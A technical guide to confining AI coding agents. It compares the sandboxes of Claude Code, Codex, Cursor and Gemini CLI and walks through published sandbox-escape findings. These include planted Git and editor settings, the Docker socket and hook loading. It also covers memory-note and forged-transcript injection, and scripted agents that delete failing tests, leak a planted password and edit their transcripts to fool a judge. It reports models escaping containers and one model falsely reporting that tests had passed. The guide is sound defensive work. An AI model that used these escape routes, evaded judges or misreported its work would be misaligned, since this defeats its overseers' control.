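Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, and its sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read most files, but they can write only in the workspace and connect only to approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in use inside the company. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies counted different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better. If users approve more than nine in ten prompts anyway,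 replacing most prompts with a fixed boundary loses little oversight.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and its users often can't judge a shell command. It therefore runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine can reach the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, while passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain. Cowork can mount a folder in three ways:

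| Mount | The agent can | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | Reference material |
| Read-write without deletion | Read, create and change files | Work that adds to a collection |
| Read-write | Also delete files | A disposable copy |

Blocking deletion prevents one of the two most common kinds of damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports, but an agent allowed to change a file can still cause the other by overwriting its contents with something useless. Read-write mounts that block deletion therefore still need a backup.

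Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant an exception. But when the machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and kept code execution inside the machine, so the agent can now help the user fix a failed start. The isolation also makes monitoring harder for companies, because their security software can't look inside the machine and administrators have to retrieve its logs afterwards.

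Anthropic says that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable in all three products, and that the failures came from components it had written itself. That is a good reason to use an existing sandbox rather than write a new one.

### What the sandbox should cover

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes. The file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, usually restricted only by the harness's own checks. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends running the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate *sandbox runtime*. The runtime uses the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap isolation but applies it to every tool.

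A sandbox that confines the harness must also permit what the harness needs. Claude Code has to reach Anthropic's servers and write to its own settings folders, so every program inside the sandbox gets the same access. A confined session could use that write access to add a hook that runs unconfined the next time someone starts Claude Code without the sandbox. The runtime blocks some of these writes automatically, and the administrator should deny writes to the other files that Claude Code loads settings from.

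A sandbox around one session also doesn't separate the agents within it. Claude Code's subagents, which the main agent starts for parts of a task, run in the main agent's process and share its sandbox configuration. If the shop's coder and grader were two subagents of one session, they would have the same rights. They should run as separate sessions, each with its own account and sandbox.

### Defaults in Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI

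OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describe how the three products confine an agent. For Gemini CLI, the table gives the default Seatbelt profile on macOS, which applies once the user has switched the sandbox on:

| | Codex CLI | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | On for shell commands that can run in it | Whole-process sandbox off |
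| Can write to | Workspace, temporary directories | Workspace, temporary directories | Project directory |
| Can read | Most of the disk | Most of the disk | Most of the disk |
| Network | Off | Built-in list of sites, plus the user's own | Open |
| If the sandbox blocks a command | Asks the user for approval | Agent may rerun it outside after a classifier's review | Asks the user to widen access for that run |

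Codex CLI has the strictest defaults, mainly because its commands start without a network connection. Cursor's built-in list covers package managers and developer tools, but also general sites such as `github.com` and `google.com`. Since October 2026, Cursor users have been able to choose a mode that requires approval for reading outside the workspace.

Gemini CLI offers much stronger protection than its default, but users have to find it in the documentation and turn it on. With Docker, the sandbox contains the project directory and any other folders the user chooses to mount, and with gVisor it also has its own kernel.

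Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that from June 18 Gemini CLI would serve only organisations with a licence and users with paid API keys, and that Antigravity CLI would replace it for everyone else. According to documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, the terminal sandbox in Google's Antigravity was initially off by default and worked only on macOS, though Google said this might change.

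### Deny by default or allow by default

Many products follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default for writing files, but not for reading them. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can't change files outside the working directory, but they can read the user's private SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials unless somebody adds those paths to a deny list. The list has to include every place where a program keeps a secret, including programs the developer installs later.

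Deny lists have another weakness on Linux. Seatbelt, on macOS, can check a pattern at each operation, but bubblewrap must be given the actual paths when it starts. Anthropic's runtime therefore searches for files such as Git hooks at launch and doesn't protect any that appear later. If the coder clones another repository during the session, it can write to that repository's hooks. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex also searches for files that match a rule such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts.

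Starting from no access avoids this problem, because a new file outside the permitted directories is closed to the agent without a rule of its own. Codex can do this with a custom profile:

```
default_permissions = "workspace-only"

[permissions.workspace-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

The first line selects the profile. `extends` inherits Codex's usual rules for the workspace, including write access and the protection of its settings. The last two lines block access to the rest of the disk, except for the system files that common tools need. Some tools will probably fail until the developer adds the paths they need.

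### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox may fail to start because a package is missing, the kernel is too old or a container blocks namespaces. The harness can then *fail closed* by refusing to run commands, or *fail open* by running them without the sandbox.

Claude Code fails open by default. If bubblewrap is missing, it shows a warning and runs commands unconfined. A developer may miss the warning, and in an unattended run nobody is there to read it. These settings make it fail closed:

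```
"sandbox": {
  "enabled": true,
  "failIfUnavailable": true,
  "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
  "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"] }
}
```

`failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` stops the agent from asking to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. It may ask by default, and the boundary then depends on a person who, as the approval figures suggest, will almost certainly say yes. `denyRead` stops shell commands from reading the home directory, which doesn't affect the shop because its files are in `/srv/shop`. An administrator should put all of this in managed settings, although developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

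Codex won't run a command on macOS if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux, it can fall back to Landlock, but it rejects policies that the available mechanism can't express. Sandlock won't start on a kernel without the Landlock features it needs, even though it could enforce part of the policy there.

Failing closed interrupts work, as Anthropic found with the first version of Cowork. Cowork's later design is a good compromise because the agent can still talk to the user during a fault, while its code stays confined to the virtual machine. When an agent is running unattended, stopping the job is nearly always better than continuing without protection.

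A sandbox can also start with the wrong policy. Anthropic's runtime starts with strict defaults if its settings file is missing, so a successful start doesn't prove that it loaded the administrator's rules.

### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory:

1. Block network connections except to known, approved destinations. Otherwise an attacker can copy data out or control the machine remotely.
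2. Block writes outside the workspace. Otherwise the agent can change a file such as `~/.zshrc`, which the shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal.
3. Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. Hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so changing them can provide a way out.

The third control applies even with approval, so only the user may change these files, by hand. It covers settings and also instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, because an attacker's text in those files would influence every later session.

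The three products' default settings only partly meet these requirements. Gemini CLI's default profile leaves the network open. Codex CLI meets the first two requirements almost completely and makes its `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only, but it doesn't protect an `AGENTS.md` file at the top of a project. Cursor protects many configuration files, but the Seatbelt profile that Haugland published in February 2026 lets agents write to the folders for rules, commands and skills. This helps users who want the agent to maintain its own instructions, but it breaks NVIDIA's third rule.

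NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't require it, presumably because a stolen secret is less useful if it can't leave the machine. In the shop, though, the coder could write a password into `src`, and the publisher would copy it to the public website. The harness also sends whatever the agent reads to the company that runs the model. Blocking reads outside the workspace should therefore be mandatory wherever an agent's output is published or the machine holds confidential files.

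### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Many AI models are now good at finding security flaws, and sandbox software can have them. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to complete a task. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that models also escaped from containers in tests by the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, always through known misconfigurations or published flaws. Newer models will probably find unpublished flaws, so a boundary shouldn't depend on one mechanism being perfect.

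Separate layers help if one flaw can't defeat them all. Suppose the bubblewrap command for the shop's tests mounts all of `/srv/shop` by mistake. The tests still run as `runner`, so they can't read the deployment key in `release`. But both the account and bubblewrap depend on the host's kernel, and a flaw there could defeat both. If the tests ran in a virtual machine, the coder's program would also need a flaw in the hypervisor, or a mistake in what the virtual machine shares with the host, to reach the host.

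Sharing less with the host leaves fewer places for such mistakes. Every mounted folder, device and connection to a program on the host is a possible route out of the sandbox, so the administrator should remove any that the task doesn't need. The shop's tests need two read-only folders and no network.

Installing updates quickly matters more as agents get better at exploiting published flaws, because the time between publication and a working attack gets shorter. Rebuilding a container's image updates the programs inside it but not the kernel, which belongs to the host. For a virtual machine, the administrator has to update the hypervisor and the guest's kernel separately.

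## Programs outside the sandbox that run what the agent wrote

A sandbox limits what an agent's processes can do, but not what other programs do with the files those processes write. Suppose `dev` joins the group `src-readers` to review the coder's work and opens `/srv/shop/src` in a code editor. The editor may run tasks listed in the folder. Its Python extension may start a copy of Python stored there. Its Git extension runs Git, which reads settings from the folder and can start programs named in them. The coder can write all these files, and any command it puts in them runs as `dev`, who can change the tests.

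An agent that can write only inside the project can therefore still affect the rest of the machine. The editor becomes a confused deputy, even though every part of it works as intended. Developers have long kept build and test commands in project files and could usually assume that a colleague had written them, but now an agent may write them after reading a stranger's message.

### Pillar's seven findings

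Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven ways past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that records when a program outside the sandbox uses a file an agent wrote, so the company benefits if the problem looks widespread. However, published advisories confirm three of the four flaws it found in Cursor. Pillar sorts the findings into four kinds of failure:

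| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings acted as code | Cursor ran hooks from a Claude Code settings file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Project settings acted as code | Cursor's Python extension ran a copy of Python that the agent had replaced | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Project settings acted as code | Cursor protected Git's settings only in their usual place | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
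| Project settings acted as code | Antigravity ran tasks from a file the agent could write | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| List of forbidden operations had gaps | Antigravity's macOS sandbox left risky system features open | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Filter judged a command by its name | Codex CLI exempted a Git command that can write files | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
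| Service outside the sandbox did the work | Agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could give orders to Docker | Only Cursor fixed it, in 3.0.0 |

The Python flaw involved a *virtual environment*, a folder that holds a project's own copy of Python and its libraries. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) reports that an agent in Cursor's sandbox on macOS could replace that copy, and that Microsoft's Python extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox. The hook flaw arose because Cursor, for compatibility, also read settings written for Claude Code. It could run the hooks in those settings at the end of an agent's turn without separate approval, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026). *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) argues that settings in another product's format need the same protection as a product's own.

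Cursor had to fix its protection of Git's settings twice. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that before version 2.5, an agent could write to the settings in a project's `.git` folder, including hooks, which are scripts Git runs at set points such as before a commit. But Git can also keep its settings in a folder with another name, and Pillar later found that Cursor's path rules missed such folders. Codex does better in one common case, where `.git` is a small file that points to the real folder. It makes both read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

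Antigravity's file tools blocked the agent from writing to some files in `.vscode`, the folder for the editor's project settings, but let it write to the file that lists tasks. The editor could then run a task from that file when the user next opened the project. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, expects that blocking this file too would help only until somebody found another that had been missed. Allowing writes only to approved paths would be safer, but it would disrupt ordinary work and still control only what the agent writes. Lisichkin would prefer that the editor not automatically run settings written by an agent.

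Google judged both Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because the user would first have to trust a project with hidden instructions or fall for a trick. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google did not patch either flaw. However, Antigravity 2.1.1, released in June 2026, a month before Pillar published its series, added some protection for the task file. It flags `.vscode` as sensitive, and in strict mode the agent must ask the user before accessing it, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. This narrows the gap, but the protection depends on a prompt that most users will approve.

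Codex's filter let certain commands run without approval and outside the sandbox because they were supposed to only display information. One of them, `git show`, can also write to a file. Fogel (2026) used it in *GitPwned* to plant a command in the project's Git settings, and the command ran when the developer later reviewed the agent's changes with `git diff`.

Bugcrowd, which handled the report for OpenAI, couldn't reproduce the flaw at first because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that one refusal doesn't guarantee another, and that nothing else would have stopped the command. OpenAI accepted the report, rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity and fixed it four weeks after Fogel reported it.

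The two remaining findings don't depend on project files. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything its profile didn't forbid, and the profile didn't block some features that can start programs outside the sandbox. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) found that the profiles of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, which deny access by default, blocked that route. But with network access on, agents in all three could reach Docker's background service, which has far more rights than they do. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) confirms that in Cursor, an agent could use the service to read and change the user's home directory.

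Lisichkin's detailed account shows that the vendors disagreed about whether the Docker problem was a flaw, although Cohen and colleagues list it as fixed. Cursor fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report but classed it as informational, on the grounds that Codex denies access to services such as Docker unless the user permits it. However, OpenAI's documentation describes that restriction as part of an optional network proxy that is off by default, so a user who turns on only network access may not have it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

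The seven findings demonstrate that a route existed, but not how often an agent would take it. Pillar's scenarios require the model to follow a planted instruction, which current models seldom do, so Google's point about difficulty has some merit. But developers open unfamiliar projects every day, and the same files can also cause harm by accident. For example, an agent could write a faulty clean-up task that the editor later runs with the user's full rights.

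### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A project can contain dangerous settings before any agent has worked on it. The three start-up flaws in Claude Code meant that a developer who opened a stranger's project only to review a proposed change could set off its hooks before agreeing to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer about trusting the folder. It advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project, loading its settings and receiving connections from the same machine as cautiously as requests from the internet.

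*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws of this type in Claude Code that could be used to run commands and steal the user's key for Anthropic's models. The flaws involved hooks, MCP server settings and environment variables, which are values that a process passes to the programs it starts. A setting can be dangerous without containing a command. For example, an environment variable can determine which server a program contacts, and the program may send its key there.

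Asking for approval first is also not enough if the approval stays valid after the files change. Check Point Research, which published Donenfeld and Vanunu's work, found that Codex CLI tied trust to the location of a project's settings, not their contents. Somebody could get a harmless entry approved and later replace it with a harmful one without triggering a new approval request. An agent working in the project could make the same replacement by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

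Tying approval to a hash of the file prevents this. The program direnv, which loads a project's environment variables when the user enters its folder, works this way. If the settings file changes, direnv ignores it until the user approves the new version.

### The rule and what it permits

A sandbox alone can't prevent these problems, because the harmful command runs outside it. The boundary has to include the programs that use the agent's files, and *no component may write anything that a more trusted component runs or loads as configuration*. A component is more trusted than another if it has at least one right the other lacks. Configuration includes any file that changes what a program does, such as one that names the server the program downloads libraries from.

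The rule is narrower than Biba's because it lets trusted components read less trustworthy files as data. For example, the publisher may copy `cart.py` and calculate its hash, but may not run it. Biba's rule would forbid the publisher from reading the file at all, which would stop the shop's pipeline.

If a pair of components breaks the rule, the developer can stop the writer from changing the file, or reduce the other component's rights until they no longer exceed the writer's. Running the tests under the separate `runner` account reduces rights in this way. If neither is possible, a person or a trusted program has to check the file before the other component uses it.

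The shop's access matrix misses some breaches because it leaves out `dev`'s own programs. Adding a row for the editor, the terminal and Git shows that anything they run from `src` has `dev`'s rights. The most common breach may be `dev` starting the coder's program to see whether it works, which involves no settings file. `dev` should start it as `runner`, in the same sandbox as the tests.

### Listing and protecting the files

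Applying the rule requires a list of the project files that each program on the host loads. These are some common ones:

| Program | Files it loads from the project | When it may run something from them |
|---|---|---|
| Git | `.git/config`, `.git/hooks` | During ordinary Git commands |
| VS Code and editors built on it | `.vscode` | When the user opens the folder or starts a task |
| Python extension | Virtual environment | When it looks for a copy of Python |
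| pre-commit, Husky | `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, `.husky` | Before a commit |
| npm, Yarn | `package.json`, `.npmrc`, `.yarnrc.yml` | When they install libraries or run a script |
| Claude Code | `.claude`, `.mcp.json` | At start-up and at set points in a session |
| Dev Containers | `.devcontainer` | When the user creates the container |

The protected paths in Anthropic's documentation are a useful starting point. They include most of these files, along with shell start-up files and the settings of several other build tools. They don't include `package.json` or virtual environments, probably because agents often have to change those.

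The developer can also observe what a program loads. On Linux, this command prints the paths that Git and its child processes look up:

```
strace -f -e trace=%file git status
```

The output includes paths that don't exist yet, which matter because an agent may be able to create them. It covers only what Git did during that one command, so the developer should repeat the test with other common commands. The developer should also run the test on a copy of the project that no agent has changed.

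The simplest protection is to keep the listed files out of the agent's directory. In the shop, `dev` can put the Git repository and the editor's settings in `/srv/shop`, where the coder can't create files, and open that folder in the editor instead of `src`. VS Code may still search the subfolders for other Git repositories, so `dev` should turn off `git.autoRepositoryDetection`. By default, Git also refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another account, and `dev` shouldn't disable this check to get rid of the error message.

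Some files have to stay in `src` because a tool looks for them there. Making `dev` their owner isn't enough, because the coder owns `src` and can rename anything directly inside it. A read-only mount does protect them. These two options make `src` writable in the coder's bubblewrap sandbox, except for the editor's settings:

```
--bind /srv/shop/src /srv/shop/src \
--ro-bind /srv/shop/src/.vscode /srv/shop/src/.vscode \
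```

The `.vscode` folder must exist before the sandbox starts, so the start-up script should create an empty one if it is missing. The same precaution makes sense for Codex, which, according to its documentation, protects `.codex` and `.agents` only when they exist as directories.

### Running helpers in the same sandbox

Protecting files one by one works badly for a virtual environment, which contains thousands of files and changes whenever the agent installs a library. It is better to run the Python extension in the coder's sandbox with no extra rights, because the agent then gains no new access by replacing the copy of Python that the extension runs.

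A development container can run most of an editor inside the sandbox. The editor's window stays on the host, while the terminal and most extensions run in the container with the project. The host still reads the `.devcontainer` folder to create the container, so the agent must not be able to change that folder.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover hooks, MCP servers, plugin monitors or the language servers that analyse code for the agent. The separate sandbox runtime can confine all of these programs or just one of them. Anthropic says the runtime also blocks writes to Git's hooks and settings, `.mcp.json` and several other files at the top of the project.

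A helper in the sandbox loses the rights it needs for some jobs. For example, the Git extension cannot push code to another machine if the key for that machine stays outside the sandbox. `dev` can review the code and push it from the host, which keeps the key away from the agent but adds a manual step.

### Reviewing files without running them

A more trusted program may run the agent's code only after a reviewer has checked it. The reviewer has to see every changed file, and `git diff` doesn't show them all. It omits new files that Git isn't yet tracking and files that Git has been told to ignore, which usually include virtual environments and personal settings such as `.claude/settings.local.json`. Both the Python flaw and the hook flaw in Cursor involved files that a reviewer relying on `git diff` would probably have missed.

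A plain comparison of two directories includes those files and doesn't load any project settings. If `/srv/shop/approved` holds the last version that `dev` accepted, this command shows the differences:

```
diff -ruN /srv/shop/approved /srv/shop/src
```

The output can be very long if `src` contains a virtual environment. It is easier to leave the environment out of the release and build a new one from the reviewed list of libraries.

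A code review tool must not run the code it reviews. Lumia Security found that Cursor's command for reviewing a pull request (a proposed set of changes) could load hooks from the repository under review and run them on the reviewer's machine. A reviewing agent should therefore work in its own sandbox, load its settings from outside the project and read the changed files only as text.

Copying files out of a sandbox can also be risky. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in `docker cp`, Docker's command for copying files out of a container. A malicious container could make the command create or overwrite files outside the destination the user chose. Docker confirmed that the flaw also affected copying from its agent sandboxes. Running the copy under an account that can write only to an empty directory limits the damage from such flaws.

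Nobody should be able to swap the files after the review. The grader already tests a fixed copy of the code and records its hash. `dev` can review that same copy and approve its hash. The publisher can require both a passing verdict and `dev`'s approval for the same hash.

### When the agent needs to change build files

The shop would stop working if the rule had no exceptions, because the web server has rights that the coder lacks and must run the coder's program. Coding agents also have good reasons to change build files. To support a new payment method, for example, the coder may need to add a library to `requirements.txt`, the list of packages for Python's installer to install. Installing a library can run code that came with it.

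Whether this change is dangerous depends on who installs the library. If `runner` installs it in a sandbox without keys, the new code gains no useful rights. If `dev` runs the installer in an ordinary terminal, the new code can read `dev`'s private files. A list of forbidden file names can't distinguish these two cases, so the developer has to choose a method based on which program will use the file:

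| Method | What the agent can do | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the change | Suggest it for `dev` to make by hand | The agent may have to wait | Hooks, editor tasks, the agent's own settings |
| Ask each time | Make the change after approval | Users approve almost every prompt | Rare changes with an attentive user |
| Hold back until review | Change its own copy freely | Somebody has to read the differences | Build files and code for release |
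| Confine every program that uses the file | Change and use the file freely | More set-up, and helpers lose access to keys | Long or unattended sessions |

Claude Code is more flexible than NVIDIA, which bans writes to agents' configuration files outright. Depending on the permission mode, it may ask the user or let the auto mode classifier decide. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve the write in advance, but a user can permit edits to the whole `.claude` folder for the rest of a session by answering one prompt. This is convenient when the task is to write a new hook, but risky if the session then moves on to a stranger's files.

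Cohen recommends that approval prompts show the command that will run and the file that contains it. A user who sees only "Allow a change to `settings.local.json`?" has little basis for a decision, whereas the full command might reveal that it sends files to an unknown address.

Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only in its default sandbox, so an agent can't commit without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic's runtime blocks only Git's hooks and settings, so the agent can still commit. This is more convenient for an agent that makes many small commits, but Codex's restriction is safer if the project's Git setup is unusual, because it doesn't depend on knowing every file in the folder that can start a program.

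In the shop, the coder rarely has a reason to change editor tasks, Git hooks or its own harness's settings, so forbidding those changes rarely interferes with its work. Changes to `requirements.txt` are common enough that the coder should make them itself. `runner` should then install the libraries for tests, and `dev` should review the list before the publisher uses it. YoloFS, the filesystem from Zhong and colleagues, can hold back such changes automatically.

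## Agents that rely on what other agents wrote

An ordinary program treats most files as data, but any file an agent reads can act as configuration, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. If the shop's publisher is a script that copies `cart.py` to the website, the comments in the file make no difference, whereas a comment can change what an agent publisher does next.

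File permissions can establish who wrote a file, but not whether its content is true or safe to follow. If only `grader` can write to `verdicts`, the publisher knows that every verdict came from that account. But the grader may have misread the test output or followed an instruction hidden in the code it was testing.

| What an agent leaves | Who relies on it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory note | Later sessions | A stranger's text becomes a standing instruction |
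| Session transcript | The resumed agent, a reviewer | It contains invented events or omits real ones |
| Task folder | Agents that share the work | One agent's update erases another's |
| Mailbox | The recipient | The recipient uses its own rights for the sender's purpose |
| Sub-agent's report | The main agent | The main agent trusts a web page's text because a sub-agent passed it on |

### Memory notes

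Many harnesses keep notes between sessions, such as build commands or the user's preferences. Li and colleagues tested three harnesses, and all three put text that an agent had written to a memory file into the model's input at the next session. Notes in the user's own memory file appeared in the input in every project. So if the coder copies a harmful instruction from a customer's message into its notes, the instruction can keep returning after somebody deletes the message.

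After finding a harmful note, `dev` should delete it and also stop resuming any session that wrote or loaded it, because the session transcript still contains the note's text.

Agents check some of the claims they read. Li and colleagues put a false date in a note and gave the agents two tasks that depended on the date, renewing a certificate and respecting a ban on changes. The agents did not act on the false date in any of the 30 runs, because they looked at the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A claim such as "`dev` has agreed to skip the price tests" is harder to check than a date, because no command on the machine can show whether it is true.

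Anthropic expects harnesses will increasingly need classifiers to inspect saved text when a session starts. Classifiers miss some attacks, so reviewing notes the way code is reviewed is safer. The coder can write suggestions to an ordinary file, and `dev` can copy the useful ones into an instruction file that the coder can't change. The start-up script must also protect or empty the other places the harness loads notes from, including the agent's home directory. For short tasks, each session can start with a clean home directory, but the agent then has to relearn what it knew.

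### Transcripts and resumed sessions

A harness saves each session's messages, tool calls and results in a transcript so the user can resume the session later. In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because its command filter rejected the form of the command. It did not protect the file itself.

Li and colleagues then added a forged record to a saved transcript and resumed the session. In all 24 runs, the three harnesses loaded the record as a message from the user. They ignored records in the wrong format in all 18 control runs, so they checked the format but not the origin. Anyone who can write to the transcript can therefore give the agent orders in the user's name, and the agent's training against prompt injection doesn't cover this case.

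The researchers don't consider this an exploit, because the forger needs write access to the user's files. But any agent that runs under the user's account has that access. The resumed sessions did not inherit the earlier permission mode, so resuming a session doesn't restore a mode that skips approval.

Harnesses don't check a transcript's integrity before loading it. Until they do, separate accounts can keep agents from altering one another's transcripts. A sandbox that covers only shell commands also helps, because the harness can save the transcript outside the sandbox, where the commands can't reach it. That sandbox doesn't cover the file tools, so they need a deny rule for the transcript's folder. A sandbox around the whole harness leaves the transcript exposed. For important work, `dev` can start a new session from a summary that `dev` has checked.

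### What a judge should read

Some teams use a second model to judge whether an agent behaved properly. Ghosh demonstrated how much the result depends on what the judge reads. Eight scripts took the place of the agent on one task. Two behaved honestly, and six each misbehaved in a different way, for example by deleting a failing test or sending out a planted fake password. Simple keyword programs stood in for the judges:

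| What the judge read | Misconduct missed |
|---|---|
| The agent's report, test logs and changed files | 4 of 6 |
| A transcript that the agent could edit | 1 of 6 |
| The harness's own copy of the transcript | 0 of 6 |

With the editable transcript, the judge missed only one case, in which a script sent out the fake password and removed two tool calls from the transcript. The harness's copy still contained both calls. The judge did notice when another script sent out the password but left the transcript alone.

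A record signed by a program outside the sandbox caught as much misconduct as the harness's copy, and it also reveals later changes. A signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When Ghosh removed the hidden calls from the signed record, the signature check failed. A log owned by another account is enough for most projects, but signing is worthwhile if other people or programs will handle the log before anyone relies on it.

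The scripts show what could happen but not how often a model would do it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript in 40 runs, although the prompt named the file in half of them. The true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. Ghosh notes that Sonnet never looked for the file, so the runs don't show that it would leave the file alone if it did.

In 5 of the 40 runs, Sonnet wrote a report saying that the tests had passed when it had not yet run them. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected all five reports before it finished. Another agent that read one of these reports before the correction would have relied on a false statement, even though the file had the right owner. The shop avoids this problem because the grader runs the tests itself.

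A judge is still needed even when the record is trustworthy. In the same 40 runs, a language model acting as judge caught the only special case in the code, which fixed rules applied to the record missed. But only the record showed that one run had tried to use the network, so it makes sense for the judge to read the protected record.

The judge's decision needs protection too. Li and colleagues found that Codex CLI's reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions, also reads the agent's justification. The harness stores the reviewer's decision in a file the agent can write to. In the shop, the decision would go in `verdicts`, which the coder can't change.

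### Task folders, mailboxes and sender labels

If the coder and the grader share a task list, one can erase the other's changes. For example, if the grader adds a task after both have read the list, and the coder then saves its older copy with one item ticked off, the grader's task disappears. In scripted tests, only Claude Code's file-writing tool blocked a write when the file had changed since the agent read it. Shell commands overwrote the newer version in all three harnesses, as did the file tools of the other two. Real models kept the other edit in all 99 valid runs by rereading the file or adding to the end. Giving each agent its own status file removes the need to rely on agents doing so.

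Agents that can read a channel meant for people can also pick up messages by accident. After the internal exercise in which Claude sent out cloud credentials, Anthropic staff posted the prompt that had worked in the company's Slack for discussion. Somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

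When a sub-agent finishes, the harness passes its report to the main agent with a label that names the sender. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent include a false label in its report:

| Harness | How it marks the report | Could the false label pass as real? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Indents every line and rewrites the false label | No |
| Gemini CLI | Puts the whole report in a quoted JSON string | No |
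| Codex CLI | Puts a plain-text label above the unchanged report | Yes |

JSON, a standard format for structured data, has quotation rules that keep text inside the report from ending the report early. Codex CLI does not separate the label from the text in this way. The researchers did not measure whether a false label changed the main agent's behaviour.

Even a correct label shows only which agent sent the report. If a sub-agent summarises a web page that contains a prompt injection, its summary may repeat the injected instruction and still be correctly labelled. Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust the summary more than the original page because it came from "us". The main agent should trust a report no more than the least trustworthy text the sub-agent read.

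Restricting the form of a report makes it safer. If a sub-agent may return only an order number and one of five complaint types, it cannot pass on an instruction from the customer's email. The sub-agent can still choose the wrong complaint type, and some tasks need free text.

### Sub-agents have their parent's rights

A sub-agent that handles text from strangers should have few permissions, but by default it has as many as its parent. Li and colleagues tested three harnesses in three permission modes, running each combination five times. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

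A main agent can't always stop a sub-task either. In all five runs, Claude Code's stop tool reported success but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the task, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. If each task runs in its own container, stopping the container ends every process inside it, whatever the harness reports.

### The confused deputy

A mailbox lets one agent ask another to use rights the sender lacks. This is useful, but it creates the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

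The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called `SYSX`. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the administrators gave it permission to write to any file in `SYSX`. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in `SYSX`. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

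Every access check worked as specified. The compiler had some rights from the administrators and others from the user, but it could not specify which it was using. Checking for forbidden names would not have helped much, because `SYSX` held other sensitive files and some users could legitimately write there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two sets of rights, but some programs soon needed more than two.

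In the shop, suppose the coder can leave the publisher a request to publish the file at a given path. The coder can't read the deployment key in `release`, but it can put the key's path in the request. The publisher can read the key, so the kernel lets it open the file, and the publisher copies the key to the public website. Checking the sender would not prevent this, because the request did come from the coder.

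### Passing a narrow right with the request

Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a token that identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would use a separate capability for its statistics. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

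Unix *file descriptors*, the numbers a process uses for the files it has open, work similarly. UT Austin's lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, suggest that a launcher with few rights should open the output file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. The kernel checks the launcher's rights when the launcher opens the file, and the compiler can then use the file only in the mode the launcher chose.

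Shell redirection works the same way. Suppose `sudo` lets the coder run a program called `submit` as `publisher`, and the coder tries to publish the key in two ways:

```
sudo -u publisher submit /srv/shop/release/key
sudo -u publisher submit < /srv/shop/release/key
```

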